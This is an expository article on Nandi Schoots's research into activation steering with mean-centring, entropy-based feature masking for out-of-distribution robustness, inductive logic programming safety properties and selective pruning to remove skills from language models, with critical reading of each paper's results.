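# Nandi Schoots's research on activation steering and neural network generalization

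## Schoots's background and her early work on robustness to new data, to mid-2023

Nandi Schoots is an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford. She works on neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognizers. Much of her research is about which parts of a network's learning still work when its data change, and how people can alter what a trained network does. She has studied ways to steer a language model by adding numbers to its internal activity, to remove a skill from it, and to train networks that can be separated into pieces. Nearly all of her papers on these topics are joint work, and other people, including researchers she supervised, led several of them.

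Schoots first trained in pure mathematics. In April 2018 she was one of the main organizers of the first AI Safety Camp, a ten-day retreat on Gran Canaria where five teams of new researchers worked on problems they had chosen. She ran the interviews and the programme. In 2019 she joined the Safe and Trusted AI CDT, a doctoral centre in London that King's College and Imperial College share. Her supervisors were Peter McBurney at King's and Murray Shanahan at Imperial and DeepMind, according to *Nandi Schoots*, a profile page by MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The CDT's early student profile, also titled *Nandi Schoots*, lists several topics she was exploring: a formal account of how arguments change beliefs, a way to learn human values from both demonstrations and debates, and environments in which artificial agents come to use language with each other. Her interest in communicating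 agents influenced the 2023 experiment described below, in which one network has to pass a message to another.

After her PhD, she moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in Alessandro Abate's group, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The group, OXCAV, works mainly on optimal control and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The Future of Life Institute's undated profile, *Nandi Schoots*, still listed her at Oxford in October 2026, but it may be out of date. The csauthors.net bibliography *Nandi Schoots* lists at least 17 papers from 2021 to 2025, counting at least one twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

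On her MATS page, Schoots writes that she hopes to "one day find natural laws that make highly specific predictions" and hold in many contexts, and that in the meantime she works on whatever has piqued her interest. Her Future of Life Institute profile gives a narrower aim, which is to use the science of deep learning to control models before and during training. It also lists side interests, including agents hiding messages in ordinary text and when two different networks compute the same thing. Her 2023 masking experiments do not yet fit the narrower aim, because they act on networks that have already finished training.

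### How a neural network works

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 gets a sum of 2. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activations, taken in order, form a vector, which can be treated as a list of numbers or as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations still depend on the input.

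Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the *residual stream*, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. A person can add to it too, and later layers will process the addition together with the earlier layers' results. Activation steering uses this to change a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Pruning* instead sets some of a trained network's weights, or whole neurons, to zero.

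*Generalization* is how well a network does on inputs it did not see in training. The usual test is fairly easy because it uses examples held back from the same collection as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* data differ in kind from the training data, as microscope slides do from holiday photographs. A network can pass the usual test and fail badly on such data because some of the features it learned (properties of the input that its activations track) were useful only in the original collection.

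### Inductive logic programming, 2021

One response to this fragility is to replace neural networks with methods that learn programs a person can read, such as inductive logic programming. Gavin Leech led a paper on the safety properties of this method, written with Schoots and Joar Skalse, and Schoots presented it at a workshop in February 2021. According to the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Nandi Schoots' paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021), the project grew out of an AI safety research program.

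Inductive logic programming is a way of learning rules from examples. In the standard definition, given in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), the system receives positive and negative examples and builds a logic program that implies all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the positive examples are pairs of people in which the first is the second's grandparent, the negative examples are other pairs, and the system also has a list of who is whose parent, which the field calls background knowledge. The system should learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. These systems can often learn from very few examples, sometimes just one, according to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), and the rules they produce are close enough to ordinary language for people to read.

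Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, compared the method with deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) on six properties. They ran no new experiments; they surveyed existing work and supplied definitions where the field had none. The properties were these:

- *Specification.* A user can write a requirement in logic and add it to the background knowledge, and a consistent learned program must then respect it. In deep learning most methods only penalize violations. The catch is that human values are hard to write in logic at all.
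- *Robustness to input change.* Renaming the symbols or duplicating an example leaves the learned program as it was. Negating a single example, however, can change it completely.
- *Control over inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions that carry a learner from a finite set of examples to a general rule. Users of logic programming can set the permitted vocabulary, the form of the rules and their maximum length. In deep learning they choose the architecture, but why training prefers some solutions over others is poorly understood.
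- *Verification.* Checking a model against a specification is intractable in the worst case for both. In practice, for a large class of specifications, one adds the negation of the requirement to the learned program and looks for a contradiction.
- *Editing after training.* One adds or deletes a clause. A neural network has no such handle.
- *Transparency.* In a small study that Leech and colleagues cite, with 16 participants, people who could read the learned program could apply a concept that they had failed to work out for themselves.

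They concluded that the method "could satisfy many of these properties in its home domains", but these advantages all depend on the data already being symbols, which photographs and speech are not. In a summary blunter than the published abstract, Leech wrote that the method lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks, and that hybrids of the two look likely to lose most of what makes it attractive. Leech and colleagues add that its record may understate its potential because far fewer people work on it, about 130 listed researchers worldwide compared with some 420 at a single deep learning laboratory. They proposed a modest role for it in specifying safety requirements. People who cannot write down a requirement can often still give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Logic programming could turn these examples into a readable rule for people to check and correct, and another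 learning system could then adopt the rule. Some researchers still use the method for its readable rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), for example, applies it to agents that learn from reward.

### Which features survive a change of data, 2023

Robustness is harder to assess in neural networks, the systems that people actually deploy, because nobody can tell from a network's weights which of its features will hold up on new data. In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) proposed an indicator that takes little compute. Dylan Cope was then a fellow doctoral student, and the two contributed equally.

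They illustrate the idea with photographs from two safaris that have the same people but different trucks. If it helps to know which trip a photograph comes from, a network will get a lot of practice at telling the trucks apart, because the type of truck is relevant to every photograph. But if a rare tree appears in only one photograph, the network may learn the exact pattern of pixels the tree makes there and be unable to recognize such a tree anywhere else. Features that divide the training data evenly should therefore be learned better, and carry over better to new data, than features that are almost always absent or almost always present.

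To test this they needed features that they could count. They trained two networks together. The *encoder* takes an image and turns it into a string of bits. The *distinguisher* receives the bits along with *k* images, and has to pick out the original from the distractors. A random guess is right one time in three with *k* = 3 and one time in twenty with *k* = 20. A channel connects the two networks. During training it adds random noise to the encoder's outputs and squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the calculation smooth enough for the usual training method. At test time it rounds each value to 0 or 1. The task needs no labels, so the same pair of networks can be used directly on a different collection of images, whereas a network trained to name ten kinds of object would have no suitable label for a tissue sample.

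Each bit then has an entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If *p* is the share of images for which the bit is 1, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A bit that is 1 for half of the images has an entropy of 1, the maximum. If it is 1 for only one image in a hundred, or for 99 in a hundred, its entropy is about 0.08.

In an appendix Schoots and Cope work out what an ideal pair of networks would do. Suppose that each bit reports whether some feature is present, that the features are independent, and that the distinguisher guesses among the images that match the message. The chance of success is then highest when every feature occurs in half of the images, and with *b* such bits it equals

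(2ᵇ / k) · (1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ᵏ).

With two bits and three images, the formula gives an accuracy of 77%. If both features occurred in only 1% of images, the general version of the formula would give 35%, barely better than guessing. Real encoders with short messages roughly matched the theory. With 8, 16 or 32 bits, every bit had an entropy above 0.8. This left too little variation to compare, so the experiments used messages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 bits, where entropies varied widely.

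After training, they replaced some of the bits with 0.5, a value that favours neither answer, and measured the accuracy again. They replaced the bits with the lowest entropy, those with the highest, or a random selection. The random selection is the most important control, because if deleting any quarter of the message improves accuracy, a gain from deleting the low-entropy quarter is no evidence about entropy.

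They trained 54 pairs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with *k* set to 3, 5, 10 or 20, and kept the 51 that converged. They then tested these on five other collections. The networks did as well on CIFAR-100 and a set of product photographs as on CIFAR-10, so Schoots and Cope dropped those two because there was no loss to repair. The other three caused losses, which were smallest on Plant Village (photographs of plant leaves), larger on Colorectal Histology (microscope images of tissue) and largest on MNIST (handwritten digits). Removing more than a quarter of the bits nearly always did damage, so they analysed removals only up to that point. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points with standard deviations, were as follows.

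| Bits removed | CIFAR-10 | Colorectal Histology | MNIST | Plant Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 1.6 ± 8.0 | −2.0 ± 14.3 | 9.4 ± 15.6 | 3.0 ± 23.7 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 ± 21.4 | −7.8 ± 19.0 | −16.6 ± 5.3 | −18.5 ± 21.8 |
| Random | 2.5 ± 12.3 | 3.4 ± 10.9 | 4.2 ± 13.7 | 2.1 ± 19.6 |

The paper's title overstates the results in this table. Removing low-entropy bits raised accuracy more than random removal did on MNIST (9.4 points against 4.2) and Plant Village (3.0 against 2.1). On Colorectal Histology, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points while random removal raised it by 3.4, so the low-entropy bits were on average worth keeping there. Random removal helped on all three collections, which means that part of the benefit comes from deleting bits of any kind. The table does support the reverse claim about high-entropy bits, since removing them reduced accuracy on all three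 collections, most of all on MNIST and Plant Village.

Schoots and Cope report that paired t-tests found all of these changes statistically significant. The tests compared each masked network with the same network unmasked, so they do not compare low-entropy removal with random removal, the comparison on which the title depends. The spreads also make the reported significance hard to understand. For 51 networks, a mean of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 23.7 has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is larger than the mean. A change of that size would need roughly 240 independent measurements to reach significance, and several measurements of one network at different masking proportions are not independent.

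To deal with the large spread, they separate the networks by the difficulty of the task they were trained on. With *k* = 3, the networks averaged between 87% and 91% on CIFAR-10, depending on the length of the message. With *k* = 20 and 512 bits, the average was 48% with a standard deviation of 34 points, so some of these networks had learned the task and others hardly had. Pooling them mixes two populations, which is a good reason to separate them. The table below shows the results for the separated networks with about a quarter of the bits removed. In each cell, the first number is the change from low-entropy removal and the second is the change from random removal.

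| Images to choose from (*k*) | MNIST | Plant Village | Colorectal Histology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.6 / 6.5 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 2.8 / 5.8 |
| 5 | 22.2 / 9.5 | 13.8 / 9.8 | 0.7 / 5.1 |
| 10 | −3.3 / −1.1 | −3.0 / −3.1 | −4.0 / 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.7 / −0.6 | −2.4 / −0.8 | −7.3 / −2.6 |

The hypothesis now looks much better for the easy tasks. On MNIST, the low-entropy bits lowered these networks' accuracy by 17 to 22 points, and removing bits at random recovered less than half of that. The spread is also smaller, at 7.5 and 8.0 points. Schoots and Cope also plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on CIFAR-10, a method from Taori and colleagues that helps distinguish robust networks from those that are simply more accurate on everything. On that plot, the easy-task networks recovered almost all of their lost accuracy on Plant Village.

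On Histology, however, random removal beat low-entropy removal at every level of difficulty, including the easy ones. The paper does not discuss this exception, though one collection out of three is a large share. Some rare features of CIFAR-10 photographs may be useful for textures under a microscope, but the experiment does not test that.

The advantage mostly disappears for the hard tasks, and Schoots and Cope say they cannot tell why. The relation between difficulty and benefit might be fundamental, or it might only reflect that these networks were worse to begin with. Training the hard-task networks until they performed as well as the easy-task ones would help separate the two explanations.

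Schoots and Cope were also puzzled by the main table's first column, which showed that on CIFAR-10, the data the networks had trained on, removing a small share of the bits at random or from the low-entropy end raised accuracy. If an encoder has learned a good code, none of its bits should lower accuracy. They first suspected overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples, because removing bits might undo some of it. But accuracy was no higher on the training images than on the held-back ones, which rules out that explanation. According to the theory in their appendix, 64 independent bits that each split the images in half would identify the right image out of three practically every time, while the trained networks with 64 bits reached 91%. The learned codes were evidently far from ideal, and Schoots and Cope leave open why training produced them. They also left for later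 work whether other systems built on the same bits would benefit from removing the low-entropy ones.

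## Mean-centring: steering a language model with a set of examples, December 2023

In the masking experiments, Schoots and Cope changed what a trained network did by deleting parts of its internal message. In December 2023 they co-authored *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, a paper on activation steering, which instead adds a vector to a language model's activations. Ole Jorgensen of Imperial College led the work, and the fourth author was Murray Shanahan, Schoots's supervisor there. The paper proposes a simple way to make this steering vector from a collection of texts that show the desired behaviour.

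### Steering by opposites

They compared their method mainly with Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The user picks two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens. The user then runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the second record from the first to get the steering vector. When the model runs on the real prompt, the user multiplies the vector by a number that sets the strength and adds it at the same layer.

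This method takes no training and only two prompts. An unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the same model with the love vector wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. Effects on toxicity were smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3.

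Turner and colleagues had found that a model keeps its abilities better when one vector is subtracted from another than when the vector for "Love" is added alone. But many behaviours, such as writing a fantasy story or naming a country's capital, have no obvious opposite to subtract. The alternatives had other drawbacks. LAT scans need a short verbal description of the behaviour. Another method needs a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to break activations down into a large dictionary of features, and training one takes a lot of compute.

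Jorgensen and colleagues somewhat overstate the need for an opposite to subtract. Turner and colleagues made their wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a single space from those for "weddings", so a nearly empty prompt can be used instead. It was less clear why subtracting a blank should help, or how to steer towards a behaviour that a few hundred examples capture better than any phrase.

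### What the subtraction removes

Jorgensen had suggested an answer in August 2023 in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. A layer's activations share a large common offset from zero, a property called *anisotropy*. Jorgensen guessed that this offset exists because transformer layers rescale each vector to a standard length before using it. Without an offset, rescaling would make weak and strong versions of the same feature identical, but adding them to an offset makes them point in different directions.

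The paper turns this into a short derivation. Run the model on the example texts and let x₁, …, xₙ be the activations at one layer, one for each token position. Suppose that each of them is a sum of three parts:

xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ.

Here f is the vector for the behaviour, αᵢ is how strongly it is present at that position, b is the offset, and vᵢ is noise, meaning everything peculiar to that position. The average over all positions is

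μ_target = α f + b + (average of the vᵢ),

where α is the average of the αᵢ. If the noise vectors are independent and centre on zero, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The offset does not shrink, because it is the same in every term, so μ_target approaches α f + b.

The remaining step is to estimate b. Jorgensen and colleagues run the model on general text from its training data, which shows no behaviour in particular, and assume that the average activation there, μ_training, is close to b. Then

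μ_target − μ_training ≈ α f.

This is mean-centring. The factor α does not matter much, since the user chooses the strength of the steering anyway.

In a two-dimensional example, let the offset be (10, 0) and the vector for love be (0, 2). The average activation on loving text is then (10, 2), which is only 11 degrees from the offset but 79 degrees from the vector for love. Adding five times this average moves an activation by (50, 10), mostly in a direction unrelated to love. Subtracting the offset from the average first leaves (0, 2), the vector for love.

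Now let hate be (1, −1), so that the average on hateful text is (11, −1). The two raw averages are less than 17 degrees apart, although love and hate are 135 degrees apart. Subtracting the hate average from the love average gives (10, 2) − (11, −1) = (−1, 3), the same as (0, 2) − (1, −1), so the offset cancels without anyone estimating it. Jorgensen and colleagues accordingly hypothesize that Activation Addition and LAT scans centre their vectors implicitly. For a difference of two averages with the same offset, this follows from algebra, and *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) relies on it when noting that centring leaves such vectors unchanged. Love minus hate still differs from the centred love vector, because it also pushes the model away from hate.

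### The three experiments

The first experiment tested whether steering could make a model less toxic. Jorgensen and colleagues cut 95 toxic online comments in half and had GPT-2 Small continue them. They steered the model with a centred vector made from 500 loving paragraphs written by GPT-3.5. They compared this with the raw average of the same paragraphs, a centred vector made from non-toxic comments, Activation Addition with "Love" and "Hate", and no steering. They searched for the settings that gave each method its lowest toxicity. One classifier scored how toxic the continuations were, and another scored how positive they were.

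The centred loving vector did best on both measures, ahead of the raw average and Activation Addition, though the paper elsewhere calls centring and Activation Addition "comparable". The vector from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of examples affects what changes. Neither classifier measures whether the text makes sense. The toxicity classifier was also trained on the same collection of comments that supplied the prompts, and the labels in that collection are imperfect. For example, one comment sampled as non-toxic reads "FFFFUUUUUUUUUUUUU".

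For the second experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 short stories in each of three genres. To see what a vector from these stories represents, Jorgensen and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to list the tokens whose output vectors match it best. These are the top five tokens at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL (some are only parts of words).

| Vector | Fantasy | Science fiction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
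| Raw average | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Centred | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The raw averages give the same five words for all three genres, as expected if the offset dominates them. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the derivation.

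They then cut the stories in half and had GPT-2 Small write 80 more tokens while steering it towards another genre. To measure the effect, they counted word stems that appear in only one genre's stories. In all three tests, steering produced more words from the target genre and fewer from the original one. They compared centred vectors only with no steering, so the tests show that these vectors work but not whether centring helps. Word counts are also weak evidence of whether the result is a good story. A single example from the larger Llama-2 7B reads well. The prompt is about a boy kicking a football. Without steering, the boy wants to become a professional player, and with the fantasy vector he finds a magical fairy in the garden.

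Anything the examples share ends up in f, so these vectors can include features the user doesn't want. In the August post, the top tokens for the centred sports-story vector included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit dramatic prose in general. When ojorgensen instead subtracted the average over stories of different genres, the top tokens included "applause", "cheering" and "scoreboard". Subtracting the average over general text removes the offset, but using a more closely matched set of texts also removes what the examples have in common besides the behaviour.

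The third experiment has the strongest numerical results. It tests *function vectors*, which make a model carry out a mapping from input to output. For example, a vector for capitals should make a model that reads "England:" answer "London". Eric Todd and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2023, with a fairly complicated method and a simple baseline that averages the activations on prompts containing worked examples of the task. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on general text from that baseline. They tested the result on GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, with no worked examples in the test prompts. The six tasks were antonyms, capitalizing words, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural.

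At layer 15, average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the improvement came from the capitals and French tasks, and the other four improved only slightly. This comparison tests centring directly, because the two conditions differ only in the subtraction. It does not show whether a centred average matches Todd's more complicated method.

Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest, so they measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which is 0 if the directions are spread evenly and 1 if they are all the same. They found a clear offset in the GPT-2 models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, but a much smaller one in Llama-2. However, differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where centring helped. The offset explains the identical word lists well, but something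 else must also affect how much accuracy improves, and the paper does not settle what it is. The measurable gains come from GPT-2 Small and GPT-J, which were already old and small in 2023, and the weaker offset in Llama-2 is a reason to doubt that newer models benefit as much.

### How well steering vectors work

Later researchers have mostly tested the difference of means, which is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this a widely used way to estimate a steering direction. Results from these tests are relevant to mean-centring because it is the special case where the negative examples are general text.

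*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its difference-of-means method is very close to mean-centring. The positive examples are answers that include the concept, and the negative examples are the model's ordinary answers to assorted instructions, the same for every concept. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that mentioned the concept but ignored the instruction scored badly. A second test measured detection, the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

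| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, three methods | 0.615 to 0.741 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than adding a difference of means, though the same vector was as good as any method at detecting the concept. A direction that detects a concept accurately can therefore still be poor at producing it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also steers along a single direction but finds it by training. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, so some of the shortfall seems to come from choosing the direction by averaging rather than from using only one direction.

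The low score for sparse autoencoders is in dispute. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. (Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen is at the Technical University of Denmark and is not Ole Jorgensen.) With these features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, one of the three fine-tuning methods in AxBench. However, the concepts were different, and prompting also scored higher than before, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since these models were trained to follow instructions, but they also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as useful mainly in research.

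Averages also hide how unreliable steering is. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions, subtracting the activations for answers that do not match the behaviour from those for answers that do. They added these vectors to Llama-2 7B Chat. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, though their vectors often pointed in quite different directions.

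Steering worked better when the differences for individual questions pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. The derivation of mean-centring assumes that a single vector f represents the behaviour in every example. If the examples share no such vector, their average will represent the behaviour poorly, however well one removes the offset. In a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that many behaviours are not well represented by a straight line in activation space.

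### What to subtract, and where mean-centring stands now

Newer results do support subtracting something from the raw average. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compares raw averages, differences of means and conceptors, which reshape the activations with a matrix instead of adding a vector. It counts a setting as degenerate if the steered answers are on average more than twice as long as normal ones, usually because the model repeats itself. With raw averages, 58% of settings were degenerate, compared with 30% for differences of means and 13% for conceptors.

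Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, which cites the mean-centring paper. Mean-centring averages activations over finished text, in which the behaviour has already appeared. They compared this source of activations with others on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks such as mentioning a given thing, writing in a given style and refusing requests. Averaging over finished answers was the weakest source, with a success rate of 20%. Using only the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model starts to answer, gave 48%. Activations from just before a model produces a behaviour therefore seem to make better steering vectors than activations from text that already contains it.

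They also varied what they subtracted. In these tests they took the activations from prompts that contain an instruction and worked examples and stop just before the behaviour would appear. They either used the plain average of these activations, or subtracted the activations for negative examples or for a matched prompt. The matched prompt had the same final question and start of an answer, but no instruction or worked examples. The success rates were as follows.

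| Model | Nothing subtracted | Negative examples | Matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

These are the best scores over many combinations of layer and strength, so settings fixed in advance would probably score lower. Still, in all three models, as in the sports stories in Jorgensen's post, subtraction helps a lot, and it helps more when the comparison text matches the examples in everything except the behaviour. Ye and colleagues did not test subtracting general text, so their results do not show how mean-centring compares with the methods they tested.

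The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists mean-centring among the standard methods. Several 2026 papers use a similar subtraction, each with a baseline suited to its purpose. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) makes a vector for a concept such as Jupiter by subtracting the average activation over 100 assorted words. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steers a model to write in a particular language by subtracting the average over the ten other languages in the study. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres the activations on the average over all the concepts it considers, then filters out directions in which the other concepts vary more than the target does.

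Mean-centring was meant to remove the need for opposites, but according to *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), most methods still depend on pairs of positive and negative examples. The paper calls this a limitation of the field. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) also uses such pairs, and notes that researchers still disagree about the best way to make a steering vector.

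## Removing a skill and steering several behaviours, late 2023 to March 2024

A steering vector has an effect only while it is being added. In the same months as the work on mean-centring, Schoots and Nicholas Pochinkov, an independent researcher, tried a permanent change by deleting the neurons that a skill depends on. They presented this method, called selective pruning, in *Dissecting Large Language Models*, a 2023 workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and gave the full account in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024). Pochinkov is the first author.

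Pochinkov and Schoots describe their method as a form of machine unlearning. The term usually refers to removing the effect of particular training examples, for instance because someone has withdrawn consent for the use of their data. Pochinkov and Schoots use it more broadly, to mean removing a model's ability on a dataset that represents a skill or behaviour. Their main test case was coding, a powerful skill that has good datasets and poses little risk in a laboratory.

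### How selective pruning works

The user supplies a *forget* dataset, such as computer code, and a *retain* dataset, such as general text, then runs the model on both and records each neuron's activations. Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that most neurons have activations at or near zero for most inputs, so they treat zero as the default and measure a neuron's importance to a dataset by how far its activations are from zero. They tried four measures, shown below with their values for a neuron with activations 0, 0, 3 and 1 on four inputs.

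- *Frequency*, the share of activations above zero: 0.5.
- *Mean absolute activation*, the average size ignoring the sign: 1.
- *Root mean square*, the square root of the average squared activation: 1.58.
- *Standard deviation*, the typical distance from the neuron's own average: 1.22.

Mean absolute activation worked most reliably, so they used it for most results. Each neuron then gets a score,

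score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose neuron A has an importance of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on text, while neuron B has 0.9 on both. A scores about 6 and B about 1. The method deletes A first, although B is more active on code, because deleting B would probably harm text as well.

The pruning runs in a loop:

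1. Run the current model on samples of both datasets and score every neuron.
2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on both datasets, then return to step 1 with the pruned model.

Fifty rounds delete every neuron of the chosen kind. A user would stop much earlier, for example when accuracy on the retain data falls to a set limit. The method scores the neurons again each round because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, deleting the same number of neurons in one go did slightly better at first, but code accuracy sometimes rose again as more neurons were deleted.

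### What the pruned models lost

Pochinkov and Schoots tested removing coding ability from several models in Meta's OPT family. In the largest, OPT-6.7B, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20% by the time accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%. When the loss on text was limited to 5%, the loss on code was about 35%. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from text, but in an image classifier, recognizing birds was easy to separate from recognizing everything else.

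Accuracy here means the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct. Many tokens in code are line breaks and brackets, so a fall in accuracy could come mostly from trivial tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots checked this by leaving out the 50 most common tokens, and found that pruning separated the two skills slightly better. They did not have the pruned models write programs, and they leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

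Which neurons the method prunes also matters. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The table shows the largest gap that pruning produced between the loss on code and the loss on text, so a higher number means more selective pruning. Dropout, in the last column, is a training technique that randomly switches off some neurons at each step.

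| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | Yes |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | No |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | Yes |

Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because a network that keeps losing neurons during training benefits from storing information in several places. Instead, feed-forward neurons were a more selective target than attention neurons in the three models with dropout, and there was practically no difference in Pythia. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized, and that applying it to attention neurons might make those more specialized too. The evidence is thin, because Pythia is the only model without dropout and the four models also differ in other ways, such as their activation functions. Training the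 same model with and without dropout would be a much better test.

They then used the method to reduce toxicity, with toxic online comments as the forget data and civil ones as the retain data. They had the models continue a single provocative opening many times, and a classifier scored the results. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.0 to 18.5 on Wikipedia text. An earlier fine-tuning method had cut the share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same 0.5 rise in perplexity.

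In Llama 2 7B, deleting 0.5% of both kinds of neuron cut the share from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%, but guessing gives 25%, so the model had started just 8.6 points above chance. After a second step of the same size, MMLU accuracy dropped to zero and perplexity passed 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step deleted a few critical feed-forward neurons, because they never saw such a collapse when they pruned only attention neurons.

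### Whether a removed skill stays removed

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesized that methods like theirs are more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to cover it up. One way to test this is to train the pruned model further and see how easily the behaviour returns. They left this to future work because retraining large models is expensive.

Later research gives reason for caution about unlearning in general. According to *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, ordinary further training on loosely related text can restore some of what a model had supposedly lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes current techniques as fragile. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, one method largely held up under further training when the others in the comparison did not.

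Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran the missing test on selective pruning. Some of the removed material returned, though usually less than with the other established methods they compared. The pruned models also tended to have less general ability. Chen and colleagues argue that lasting removal depends more on which weights a method changes than on how far it changes them, which favours selective pruning's central comparison of forget and retain data. Their own method makes that comparison for single weights instead of whole neurons. Less of the removed material returned, but general ability again fell somewhat. These tests are encouraging for the 2024 hypothesis, but they concern particular bodies of knowledge, and a skill as broad as coding might behave differently.

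### Steering against a broad skill

Steering can also weaken a skill and, unlike pruning, is easy to undo. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, March 2024) tested how broadly steering can be applied. Teun van der Weij of Utrecht University was the main author. Schoots and Massimo Poesio supervised, Schoots for longer and more intensively.

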